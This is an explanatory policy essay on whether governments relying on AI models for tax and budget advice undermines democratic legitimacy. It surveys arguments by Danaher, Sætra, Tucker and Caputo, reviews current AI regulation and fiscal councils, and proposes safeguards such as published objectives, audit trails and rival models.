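Citizens in the imaginary country have equal influence over the budget only in the sense that none of them has any. The people who designed the system do have some influence, and the citizens did not choose them. This concern also applies to real governments that buy AI systems. Engel (2026) warns in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the more AI models shape new rules, the more legislative power moves to private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

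Stone and Mittelstadt argue that using AI to exercise an existing power, such as the power to tax, needs fresh authorisation when the technology changes who holds the power or how they use it. The maker of COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A supplier whose model drafts tax options could similarly gain influence over whose income counts for more. But if a minister considers the model's advice and then really does decide for herself, she still holds the power that voters gave her.

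### Danaher's argument and the objection to it

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

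Danaher's example of how this could happen is an Amazon warehouse. A computer assigns each item to any free shelf, rather than keeping books with books, and records where it went. This saves space and time, but no worker can find anything without the computer. Danaher fears that a series of changes to government could each improve results but together leave people unable to manage without machines.

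How much people need to understand is open to dispute. Danaher thinks they need to understand more than a system's general purpose, but not every technical detail. The bus driver would need to know more than that the budget aims at growth and fairness. He would need to know, for example, that the advice is based on the assumption that people who lose the credit will work longer hours, so that he could point out that his depot has no extra shifts.

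The second premise is partly a claim about technology. Danaher gives three reasons why understandable systems are hard to build: companies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each program depends on many others. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, replies that the problem may be overestimated, because many systems use fairly simple models and some methods for explaining the outputs of complex ones are promising. This reply works better for a revenue forecasting model than for a language model, because a language model's fluent explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

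Danaher does not think expert review would solve the problem. Citizens would have to trust the few people able to understand the system, which would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Citizens already trust experts to produce official forecasts. Danaher accepts this kind of reliance but sees it as a compromise to improve on if possible. He also sees benefits in algorithms, such as catching tax evaders, and doubts that blocking them would be right.

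Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this argument oversimplifies. In his view, opacity makes government illegitimate when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, not by itself. In a secret ballot, for example, nobody can find out why each person voted as they did, but this does not make the election illegitimate, because voters owe nobody an explanation. A chancellor does owe the public an explanation for a tax, so she breaches a duty if she hides her reasons.

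Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. If he is right, Danaher has not shown why rule by algorithms would be illegitimate.

The objection has less force against AI advice, because a chancellor has the same duty to explain a tax whoever wrote her briefing. She fails in that duty if she relies on an opaque model's number that she cannot justify. The bus driver could still object that nobody he elected had chosen to cut his tax credit, even if the system published a perfectly clear account of its reasons. Participation is therefore harder to replace than understanding, the other of Danaher's two requirements.

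### The case for letting a machine govern

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks what a society should do if it discovered a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests its policies achieve the goals far better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra's argument for using such a box, or an AI system as good as one, has three premises:

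1. We should judge policies by a society's fundamental values, and the first purpose of politics is to discover what those values are.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In some complex areas, including parts of economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

The third premise was hypothetical. Sætra did not believe AI could do this in 2020, but he mentioned the AI Economist's simulated taxes as a hint of what might come.

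Sætra answers five objections. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live a full life. He replies that few people help to make policy now, and that more might join in if politics were about basic values instead of technical details. A related objection is that people will not accept a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. He replies that everyone would be equally free to debate the goals and equally excluded from working out the policies. People could also help design the system. Participants did this for a food donation service, which became more efficient and seemed fairer to them.

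Others object that machines are not moral beings and should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra thinks this would rule out far too much, including automatic braking in cars. Another objection is that nobody could understand how the system reaches its decisions. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge them by results. Critics also object that nobody would be accountable. He suggests holding the system's producers legally responsible, or appointing a human council to supervise it.

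Sætra and Danaher disagree most directly about existing experts. Danaher sees our dependence on them as a defect that algorithms would make worse. Sætra asks only whether AI would improve on what we have. He suggests judging by results, but this suits inflation better than a budget, because a budget's success depends on what people wanted from it.

His defence depends on people keeping control of society's fundamental values and direction through a democratic process. They must also be able to monitor the system, step in when it fails and return to human decision-making if they want to. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour.

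The condition about values is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose parliament tells the box to raise growth and reduce child poverty, and the box finds two possible budgets. One adds 0.3 percentage points to growth and lifts 100,000 children out of poverty. The other adds 0.1 points and lifts out 300,000. Parliament's instruction doesn't settle which is better. The second budget is better if parliament values 0.1 points of growth as much as lifting 80,000 children out of poverty, but the first is better if parliament sets that number at 120,000.

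A whole budget contains hundreds of choices like this, and the AI makes any that parliament leaves open. If parliament settles them all, it has done most of the political work of writing the budget. Sætra says that technical questions are political too, which is why he calls the arrangement a technocracy.

Parliament would also need a system that followed its instructions. Engel describes an experiment in which researchers gave four language models dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, Claude was much less likely to choose this than the other models. The researchers then told the models to follow strict moral duties, to maximise the total benefit or to balance the two. Gemini responded well to either of the first two instructions, Mistral's model responded somewhat and Llama hardly changed. It was difficult to get Claude to decide by total benefit.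 Decisions about tax credits are very different from life-and-death dilemmas, and newer models may behave differently. But a parliament that set goals for such a system would have to test whether the system was pursuing them.

Sætra has since put more weight on the risks to democracy. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that if we value human involvement in politics, we may need new and stronger defences of it. He also warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI.

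### Do people want influence or results?

Political scientists distinguish between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. The imaginary budget system has plenty of output legitimacy but almost no input legitimacy. How much people would mind this lack of participation is partly an empirical question.

Engel and two colleagues tested this in a laboratory. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, the computer chose the recipient at random. Participants could pay a small amount to have a say instead. In one version the most popular organisation received everything, in another the top three shared the money, and in a third each organisation's share depended on its votes.

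The more influence participants had, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them believed, correctly, that other people would also choose organisations they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of having a say.

This gives some support to Sætra, since people who want influence only to get results might accept a machine that delivered them. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and the alternative to having a say was random choice, which was unlikely to produce the results people wanted. It is also weak evidence about the bus driver, because legitimacy matters most to people who lose, and participants mostly expected to be content with the outcome.

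Direct evidence on attitudes to AI in government is mixed. Engel notes that early research found strong "algorithm aversion", a tendency to avoid algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake. Later studies found that attitudes depend on context and that better design can change them. For example, giving people reasons for a decision can make them see it as fairer.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. He compares AI with social media, which gave far more people a chance to be heard but led many to ask why a few companies should make the rules. He suggests that people would be more likely to accept AI systems if institutions they already recognise set the rules, explained them in familiar terms and offered a real chance to challenge decisions.

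Public acceptance would not prove that a system was legitimate, though. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came to light, and that people are slow to question institutions they use every day. After 20 years of good budgets, citizens of the imaginary country might be content with the system and still have no way to change what it does.

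### How far the case for central banks carries over

Democracies already give some power to unelected experts, and independent central banks are the clearest economic example. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports this within limits. He argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that reducing technocrats' power would strengthen both legitimacy and political stability. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) proposes tests for when a legislature should hand a task to an independent body. The table applies the main tests to interest rates and the budget.

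| Tucker's test, in brief | Interest rates | Taxes and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Can politicians state a clear goal? | Yes, such as 2 per cent inflation | Only for parts, such as a limit on borrowing |
| Are public preferences fairly stable? | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | No, they often differ from one government to the next |
| Do politicians struggle to keep their promises? | Yes, especially before elections | Partly, since they can leave debts to their successors |
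| Do the tools work, and can outside experts judge their use? | Mostly | It depends on the measure |
| Can the body avoid big choices about values and who gains? | Mostly | No |
| Can the legislature oversee it? | Yes, against a published target | With difficulty, since success has no single measure |

Even the column for interest rates overstates the case for independence. Chatham House, a think tank that studies international affairs, argues that giving power to central banks and other independent bodies is deeply political because their decisions affect groups very differently. When the European Central Bank (ECB) intervened heavily during the euro crisis of the early 2010s, its policymakers often insisted that they were not redistributing anything, which Chatham House considers wrong. If the case for independence is open to challenge for interest rates, it is much weaker for deciding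 who pays income tax.

Some parts of fiscal policy, such as forecasting, are better suited to delegation. Forecasting has a clear goal, accuracy, and ministers are tempted to prefer optimistic forecasts. Britain gave the job to an independent body for much the same reason that it gave control of interest rates to the Bank of England. An AI system that helped with forecasts would therefore pose fewer problems of legitimacy than one that recommended which taxes to raise.

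The argument for central bank independence is also hard to extend to AI advice. Independence makes promises of low inflation believable because a chancellor cannot quietly overrule the bank. AI advice does not bind her in this way, because she can quietly ignore it, rewrite the adviser's instructions or switch to another model. To make it work like a central bank, the government would have to make the advice hard to reject, and it would then be more than advice.

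Tucker also relies on central bankers' concern for their reputations to keep them to the goal they accepted, but a language model has no career to protect. Central banks also get their powers openly. The Labour government elected in 1997 made the Bank of England independent, and Parliament could take that independence away. But an AI system can gain influence through a software contract and a change in office habits, without a vote. Sætra calls this "AI creep" and wants societies to debate it in advance.

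### When advice becomes rule

Formal powers are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The governments of Russia and the United Arab Emirates both describe AI as an adviser, which could be formally true even if they always followed its advice. But frequent agreement does not prove that the AI is in control, because a minister might accept 95 of its 100 recommendations on their merits. A better test is whether she could realistically have rejected them.

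Sometimes a government can't reject advice without serious consequences. In 2011, as investors demanded higher returns to lend to Italy and Spain, the ECB wrote confidentially to both countries' prime ministers to press for action. The bank had no authority over their budgets, but according to Chatham House, it repeatedly asked governments to commit to fiscal discipline and economic reform, and implied that its support depended on it. A government that needed that support could hardly refuse.

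Fear of blame could press a government to follow an AI system's advice, much as a lender's power to withhold loans can press it to follow the lender's. Imagine a chancellor who thinks her own plan has a 60 per cent chance of working and the model's plan a 50 per cent chance. She expects to be blamed if the plan she chooses fails, and to be blamed twice as much if she has overruled the model. If the blame for a failure after following the model counts as 1, her expected blame is 0.5 if she takes its advice and 0.8 if she does not. Overruling the model would be safer for her only if she were more than 75 per cent sure of her own plan. A country could thus end up with the plan that its elected chancellor thought was worse.

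A minister can also lose control before she sees any advice. If she needs £10 billion, a model might offer her a rise in sales tax or fuel duty, or a freeze in income tax thresholds. She can choose among them, but the list already leaves out a tax rise aimed at people who live mainly on capital gains. Human officials narrow the options too. During the euro crisis, politicians presented some decisions as *alternativlos*, German for "without alternative", when there were alternatives they preferred not to consider.

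Unlike a single AI model, human officials often disagree with each other. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes this disagreement as a safeguard, because officials with different views and incentives can resist a concentration of power. In a finance ministry, the tax team might want a wider tax base while the welfare team warns about the effect on poor families. If one model drafts the whole briefing, the minister may never learn that there were grounds for disagreement.

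Advice is most powerful when nobody else can produce an alternative. An opposition party that dislikes a costing but has no model can say only that the figure seems wrong. Economists could criticise the 2025 American tariffs in detail because the formula and the trade data were public. They would have had much less to say if the tariffs had come from a private model running on confidential data.

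### Could AI widen democratic control?

If advice gains power when there is no competing advice, cheap AI could help by supplying some. Few opposition parties can afford a team of tax modellers, and many countries have no equivalent of Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer to estimate what the parties' promises would cost. An AI system could give a small party, a charity or a local newspaper its own estimate of the cost of a tax cut overnight.

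An opposition party could challenge the government's model without understanding every part of it. It might question just one assumption, such as how much more people will work when taxes fall. Parliament could then debate that assumption instead of repeating slogans.

AI might also help people who find budget debates hard to follow. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one chapter argues that public debate favours those who already know the right vocabulary. The chapter suggests AI could put official documents into plainer language and help people turn their own experience into arguments, though it warns about bias and false information. A bus driver, for example, could find out how the budget would affect him and write to his representative before the vote.

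Engel adds that AI makes it much cheaper to organise voters and start new parties, which helps people the existing parties ignore. But AI also lets a campaign send each voter a different message and hide the parts of its programme that voter would dislike. A party could tell one household about a tax cut and another about higher benefits without telling either how it would pay for them.

Danaher doubts that giving everyone an AI assistant would put citizens on equal terms with governments. Most people would have to use a system that somebody else designed, and might defer to it. He points to chess teams made up of people and computers, where top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen who replaces the ministry's unexplained number with an assistant's unexplained number has a second opinion but doesn't understand the issue any better.

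More numbers would not always improve debate. If the government says a tax cut will cost £9 billion, and two parties use AI to produce estimates of £6 billion and £12 billion, voters may conclude that all three are propaganda. Rival costings are most useful when they start from the same baseline and state their assumptions, so that people can see why they differ.

In the imaginary country, each opposition party could ask the budget system for a plan that followed its own priorities. Parliament could compare the plans, debate them and vote. Even if it chose the same budget as before and the bus driver still lost £600, he would know who had voted for the budget and what the alternatives were, and he could support a party that promised to restore his tax credit.

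That would require the parties to have the government's data as well as its software. Danaher warns that the benefits of data mining go mainly to those who control large datasets, and finance ministries hold tax and benefit records that nobody else can see. A party with an excellent AI system but only a small public survey might estimate the cost of a change to income tax quite well, but have little idea how much a new tax on a few thousand very rich families would raise.

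## Rules and institutions for checking AI fiscal advice

Contestability is the practical ability of outsiders to reconstruct, question and replace a piece of advice. For example, an opposition party that cannot see the ministry's tax records will struggle to contest an official estimate of what a tax on very rich families would raise. The party needs the data, method and assumptions to reconstruct the estimate, someone who has to answer its questions, and an estimate of its own that is good enough for Parliament to use instead.

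Outsiders can have one of these abilities without the others. Critics rebuilt the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 within two days and worked out different rates, but nobody had to answer them. A parliamentary committee can summon a minister but often cannot redo her figures.

### What existing rules cover

Most rules on AI in government protect people from unfair decisions about their own cases, such as a refused benefit, so they mostly don't cover advice to ministers on tax policy.

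The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These are AI in certain regulated products and the systems listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas including education, policing, borders and elections. The list does not include forecasting revenue, costing measures or advising ministers.

The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, an official guide to this part of the list, all concern decisions about particular people. One is a system that recommends whether a person should receive unemployment benefit, which counts as high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. An AI system that advises a minister to cut every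 jobseeker's benefit by €10 a week is therefore probably not subject to the strict rules that would apply if it advised an official to make the same cut for one jobseeker. A lawyer might still argue that advice to cut a benefit for everyone comes under "reduce".

Taxes are even further from being covered by the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tax remission from the entry on benefits, on the grounds that it is not a benefit as such, even if it helps people financially. The entry on elections covers only systems intended to influence votes, and only if voters see the output directly. It would cover a chatbot that a party built to win support for its tax plans, but not a system that helped a chancellor design a popular budget. The Commission published these drafts on 19 May 2026 and invited comments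 until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), so the details could change.

The duties do not apply yet, even to the systems on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The Commission can add uses to the list, but the law is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a poor growth forecast is hard to classify as any of these harms.

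In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office set extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). A model that suggested a tax rate to the Treasury secretary would probably not count, because Congress sets most taxes and its members decide for their own reasons.

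Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions such as whether to grant a permit, but a budget is not an administrative decision.

British departments have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect. A model that costs a national tax arguably qualifies, but a general chatbot that an official uses to draft a submission might never be recorded. The Aqua Book, Britain's guidance on the quality of government analysis, does cover advice to ministers. It followed the collapse in 2012 of a competition to run west coast trains, when officials found errors in the government's modelling. Under the guidance, someone other than the analyst should check the work, with more effort where more is at stake. This applies equally to a costing by a language model. But the checks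 take place inside government, so outsiders cannot tell how well they were done.

Australian agencies publish statements about how they use AI. The Department of Finance, which oversees government spending, discloses in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* that its staff use AI to support policy analysis, among other tasks. It commits not to use AI for "decision making and administrative action", and not to approve any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards. A university project keeps past versions of these statements so that readers can see what changed. Few governments tell the public this much about AI in fiscal advice, but the department's statement does not identify which advice AI contributed to, so nobody could use it to reconstruct a costing.

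| Rule | Does it cover advice to a minister on taxes? | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk AI | No | Nothing for this kind of advice |
| US memo on high-impact AI | Probably not | See a list of agencies' AI uses |
| Canada's directive | No | Nothing for this kind of advice |
| UK transparency records | Possibly, for specialised tools | Learn that a tool exists and what it does |
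| UK Aqua Book | Yes | Ask whether officials followed it |
| Australian transparency statements | Yes, in general terms | Learn that staff use AI for policy analysis |

### Whether outside checkers improve forecasts

Many countries already have an independent fiscal institution, so they do not need a new AI law to have AI advice checked outside the ministry. The best recent evidence on whether these bodies help comes from *Does oversight pay off* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026). The paper compares actual outcomes with the forecasts that governments in 55 European and Latin American countries published alongside their budgets between 1998 and 2019.

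Metz and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that create a fiscal institution with the change over the same years in countries without one. Simply comparing countries with and without an institution could mislead, because well-run countries may be more likely to have one. In an invented example, a country sets up a fiscal council in 2010, and its average error in forecasting growth falls from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0. Over the same years, the average error in countries without a council falls from 1.4 to 1.2, perhaps because the world economy has become calmer. The council's estimated effect is the country's improvement of 0.5 points minus the general improvement of 0.2, or 0.3 points. Because countries created their councils in different years, researchers can repeat this comparison many times, so the result doesn't depend on a single calm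 or turbulent year.

After countries introduced these institutions, errors in forecasts of growth, government revenue and government spending all fell by amounts that Metz and colleagues describe as economically meaningful. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. The researchers think this delay fits an explanation based on reputation. A ministry has less to gain from optimism when an independent body examines its forecasts every year, but it learns this only after a few rounds of criticism.

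The method assumes that without the new councils, errors would have changed at the same rate in both groups of countries. This may not hold, because governments often create a council alongside new budget rules, after a debt crisis has made everyone more cautious. Still, the finding is firmer than earlier evidence. In a 2018 paper for the IMF, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues found only tentative evidence that countries with a fiscal council had more accurate forecasts.

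It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. The data end in 2019, and the explanation concerns people who might skew a forecast to please a minister but stop when watched. A language model that uses the wrong survey will not become more careful because a fiscal council reviews its work. The officials who chose the model might become more careful if its errors appeared under the ministry's name. They would also need to learn faster than in the past, because revenue forecasts took four to five years to improve and a ministry could replace its AI systems several times in that period.

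An outside forecaster needs independent information as well as legal independence. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared deficit forecasts by 15 European governments with those by the European Commission and the OECD for the same deficits. The international bodies' forecasts had, to some extent, the same problems as the governments' own. This is probably because a government knows things about its own budget that outsiders don't. Outside forecasters who try to infer that knowledge from the official forecast may also adopt some of its political optimism. A fiscal council that asked the ministry's AI system to explain the ministry's figures would run the same risk.

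### How the checkers handle AI themselves

Fiscal institutions have begun to use AI in their own work, and outsiders need to be able to contest that work too. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, which costs policies for members of parliament, is unusually open about what it does. According to its *AI transparency statement* (2026), staff mostly use AI to summarise meetings, search for information and help draft documents and code. For example, when a member of parliament sends a costing request as a PDF, an AI tool can copy the details into the registration form, and an employee checks them before submitting the form.

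The office keeps registers of the AI tools it has approved and of the staff who may use them. It blocks unapproved tools, tests each tool before adopting it, and requires staff to report faults to its chief operating officer. Staff must also be able to "explain, justify and take ownership" of any advice they used AI to produce.

The Parliamentary Budget Office promises to make it obvious when content is completely AI-produced and no human has reviewed it. A costing that a language model drafted and an analyst skimmed would not need a label, although errors are more likely to get through that way. *PBO strategic position on AI adoption* (June 2026) rules out letting AI make final decisions and warns that the faster pace of work with AI can erode quality and burn out staff. That worry is sensible because the office's clients may start to expect costings overnight.

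Audit offices could check whether ministries keep to rules like these, but many are still learning to use the technology. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026) drew on consultations with 15 audit institutions in 14 countries and the European Union. Most use of AI was at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and tools in everyday use. The institutions had limited technical expertise, and their data was scattered across different systems. The consultations were about auditors' own use of AI, but an office that lacks the skills to run an AI system will also find it hard to audit a finance ministry's. Auditors also depend on what ministries disclose, and the OECD reports that audit bodies have called for more openness about how AI projects in public finance perform.

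The most detailed guidance for central banks is the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a task force of seven central banks in the Americas, including those of Brazil, Canada and the United States. It recommends ten actions, such as setting up a committee from several departments, keeping an inventory of AI tools, assessing risks before a tool goes live and reporting incidents afterwards. It advises human experts to treat everything that generative AI produces as a draft, because "output can seem accurate even when it is not". It advises security staff to monitor network traffic for AI tools that colleagues use without permission. Such monitoring would help ministries too, since they know little about their staff's informal use of AI.

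The task force built its advice on a system that banks already use, the "three lines of defence". The staff who use a tool are the first line and manage its everyday risks. A separate risk team monitors them, and internal auditors check both. This is good practice, but all three groups work for the central bank. The task force also advises banks to disclose their use of AI and communicate clearly about it, but its guidance does not give a parliamentary committee the inventory or the incident reports, so a committee would have to ask for them.

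### A fuller record, and machines to read it

Caputo's proposal is the most ambitious attempt to open AI-assisted government to outsiders. It starts from what he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Complicated technology requires expert agencies, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to oversee it. He traces the trap to 1887, when the American government created its first modern regulatory agency to deal with the railways. Governments have responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons, but those records have become so long that few people can follow them.

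He wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that overseers can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Contestability requires slightly more, because someone can fully understand a costing and still be unable to produce a better one.

Caputo suggests three changes to American law. An agency that used AI in a decision would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record, documenting the system's purpose, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version it used. A "material-model-change trigger" would define when an update to the system amounts to changing the rule it applies, in which case the agency would have to go through a formal procedure again. Under "deference to audit", courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their AI systems to a set standard.

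Many decisions can rely on one audit of a whole system, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But the audit can give false assurance. If auditors find that a costing system makes serious errors in 3 per cent of its costings, a court or committee that defers to the audit will accept those faulty costings too, unless somebody also examines costings individually.

AI could help a court or committee read all this by searching the long record, putting technical passages into plain language and picking out the assumptions that matter most. With such a tool, a member of Parliament could have gone into the hurried debate on the 2023 National Insurance cut knowing how old the evidence behind the employment estimate was. Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic version with existing technology. He is more tentative about a further step, in which reliable methods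 of inspecting AI systems would let courts check whether an agency's reasoning was right, as well as whether it had followed the procedure.

However, AI makes records easier to write as well as to read. A ministry that wanted to hide a weak assumption could bury it in 5,000 pages of AI-generated analysis, and the committee's AI system might not find it, particularly if the ministry and the committee used the same model.

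The proposal also fits regulators better than finance ministries. American courts regularly review whether an agency had good reasons for a rule. A tax cut normally requires a law, and courts do not strike down laws for poor costing. For a budget, the dossier would have to go to a parliamentary committee and a fiscal council, which could embarrass the minister but not overturn the decision.

### One measure under six safeguards

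Suppose a finance minister wants to save £1 billion. The country pays a tax credit to 2 million low-paid working families, and the credit shrinks by 40p for every pound a family earns above £10,000. A language model with access to the ministry's data recommends raising the 40p to 45p. A family earning £22,000 would lose an extra 5p for each of the 12,000 pounds it earns above the threshold, or £600. The average loss across the 2 million families would be £500, which adds up to £1 billion.

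**Published objectives.** The ministry has to publish the goal it gave the model and any weights between competing aims. In this case, an official had asked for the saving "with the smallest loss of employment", which gives no weight to child poverty. A measure that made thousands of children poorer would therefore look as good as one that did not. An opposition party can ask for the exercise to be repeated with poverty included once the goal is public. Auditors could also check whether the advice served that goal.

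**Several options.** The model has to present at least three ways of saving the money and show who would lose from each. At least one has to come from officials or the fiscal council, because a single model may keep returning to similar ideas. Each of these options would save £1 billion if nobody changed their behaviour:

| Option | Family on £12,000 | Family on £22,000 | High earner |
|---|---|---|---|
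| Withdraw the credit faster | Loses £100 | Loses £600 | Loses nothing |
| Cut the credit by the same amount for every family | Loses £500 | Loses £500 | Loses nothing |
| Limit pension tax relief for 1 million high earners | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses £1,000 |

Showing a minister alternatives alongside the recommendation can raise issues, such as pensions, that the minister might otherwise never have thought about. Officials can defeat this safeguard by adding two hopeless options to make their favourite look good, so the minister should ask for the strongest case for each option.

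The ministry's software automatically saves a full audit trail, including the code. A reviewer who opens it finds that the model took the number of families from a three-year-old survey. Wages have risen since, and only 1.8 million families still receive the credit. At £500 each, the saving is £900 million. The finished paper gave the source only as "the latest survey", so a reader without the audit trail would have had no reason to doubt it.

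**Notice of model changes.** The ministry keeps 50 old costings with answers that experts have agreed, and reruns them each time the supplier updates the model. If any answer moves by more than 2 per cent, the ministry must tell the fiscal council and explain why. This is one way to apply Caputo's trigger. A month before the budget, an update raises the estimate for the tax credit from £900 million to £980 million, with the same data and question. Several of the old costings for benefits also rise, because the new version assumes some families will not bother to claim a smaller credit. That assumption may be right, but without the test, officials could have mistaken the extra £80 million for good news about the economy. Officials go back to £900 million until the council has considered the new assumption.

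The fiscal council costs the measure with its own model before it sees the ministry's answer. The ministry assumed that nobody would work less. But families in this country also pay 28p in tax on each extra pound they earn, so the change would reduce what they keep of that pound from 32p to 27p. The council estimates that 100,000 families would respond by earning £2,000 a year less. Each would receive £900 more in tax credit and pay £560 less in tax, which would cost the government £146 million in total. The estimated saving is now about £750 million, a quarter less than the minister first heard. It is also doubtful that the measure still meets its stated goal of protecting employment.

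The council found this because it used a different assumption. If it had also used the ministry's old survey, it would have estimated a saving of about £850 million, and no one would have noticed that the number of families was outdated. Merola and Pérez describe this risk.

**Limits on dependence.** The ministry must be able to repeat the costing without its main supplier. It keeps the code and data in a form that other systems can use, and twice a year it runs a few important costings on a second company's model or on one that it hosts itself. Officials could then carry on if the supplier raised its prices, withdrew the old version or had an outage in budget week. The BIS guidance warns that suppliers can change their terms of service without notice. The contract should therefore guarantee access to the version behind each budget for several years, in case a committee wants to rerun the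 costing.

| Safeguard | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published objectives | Ministers find it harder to change their reasons afterwards | Aims that nobody wrote down |
| Several options | Analysis of measures that ministers will mostly discard | Ideas that nobody had |
| Audit trail | Some storage and staff time, and more secrets to protect | A question typed into a chatbot on a private phone |
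| Notice of model changes | About a day of checking for each update | Changes that affect only new kinds of measure |
| Rival model | Several specialists and access to confidential data | Errors in data that both sides use |
| Limits on dependence | A second contract and less convenient software | Mistakes that both companies' models make |

The rival model is the most expensive of the six. It also does the most for contestability, because only it gives outsiders an alternative to the ministry's figure. A country that can't afford it could still require the audit trail, which would let a university or think tank do some of the same work after the budget.

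The minister could accept that the saving is £750 million and go ahead anyway because she thinks the tax credit is too generous, but members of parliament would know what they were voting for.

### Secrecy, delay and box-ticking

Finance ministries keep budgets secret because investors could profit from a leak, and people who learned of a new tax in advance could move their income to avoid it. A ministry therefore should not publish everything while it is still working on the budget, but it can allow confidential review. Britain's Treasury already shows its list of measures to the Office for Budget Responsibility weeks before the chancellor's budget speech. A fiscal council could receive the audit trail on the same terms, and the ministry could then publish the objective, the data sources and the code for each chosen measure on budget day.

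Publishing rejected options is more difficult. A minister who expected them to appear in the next day's newspapers would stop asking for options in writing. The council could keep the rejected options confidential for a few years and meanwhile confirm publicly that she had seen at least three serious alternatives. That would protect frank advice, but voters would learn about the pension option only after the families had lost their money.

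AI creates a new way for confidential information to leak, since a question about an unannounced tax may pass through a supplier's computers. Australia's Department of Finance forbids staff to enter sensitive or classified information into public AI tools and gives them a protected system for more confidential work. The rule depends on the protected system being good enough that staff aren't tempted to use public tools instead.

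Delay is a real problem for a decision made the night before a budget, but less so for ordinary measures, which officials work on for weeks. The simplest rule is to let the minister announce a late measure only with a statement that nobody independent has checked it, as happened with one British measure in October 2026. In an emergency such as a pandemic, the government could act first and publish the record within about a month. This would give ministers a reason to call everything an emergency, so the law could make unchecked measures expire after a year unless parliament renewed them following a proper review.

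If a ministry produces 200 costings a year and a full review of each takes five days, reviewing them all would take 1,000 working days. That would occupy between four and five full-time analysts, which is most of the technical staff at a typical fiscal institution in the European Union. Reviewing only the 20 largest measures would take 100 days, but officials might then split a big measure into smaller ones to avoid review, and an error repeated across many small costings would go unnoticed. Reviewing ten of the remaining costings, chosen at random, would take another 50 days and give every costing some chance of being reviewed.

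Even a well-designed check can become a form that people fill in without thinking. Caputo's history of American regulation is largely about this problem. In one case he describes, the government took three years to change a single number, the legal limit on fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page explanation where the law asks for a "concise general statement". Each requirement had a purpose, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. Six new safeguards for AI could have the same effect on budgeting, especially if ministries used AI to fill in the forms.

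Publishing how often each safeguard changes something would help show whether it is useful. If the fiscal council reviewed 30 costings and altered none, its reviewers might be careless or the ministry's work might be excellent. Planting a few known errors would help show which. A safeguard that missed the planted errors would need better staff or more time, while one that caught them but seldom found a real mistake could apply to fewer measures. Legislators could also give each requirement an end date, so that somebody had to make the case for keeping it.
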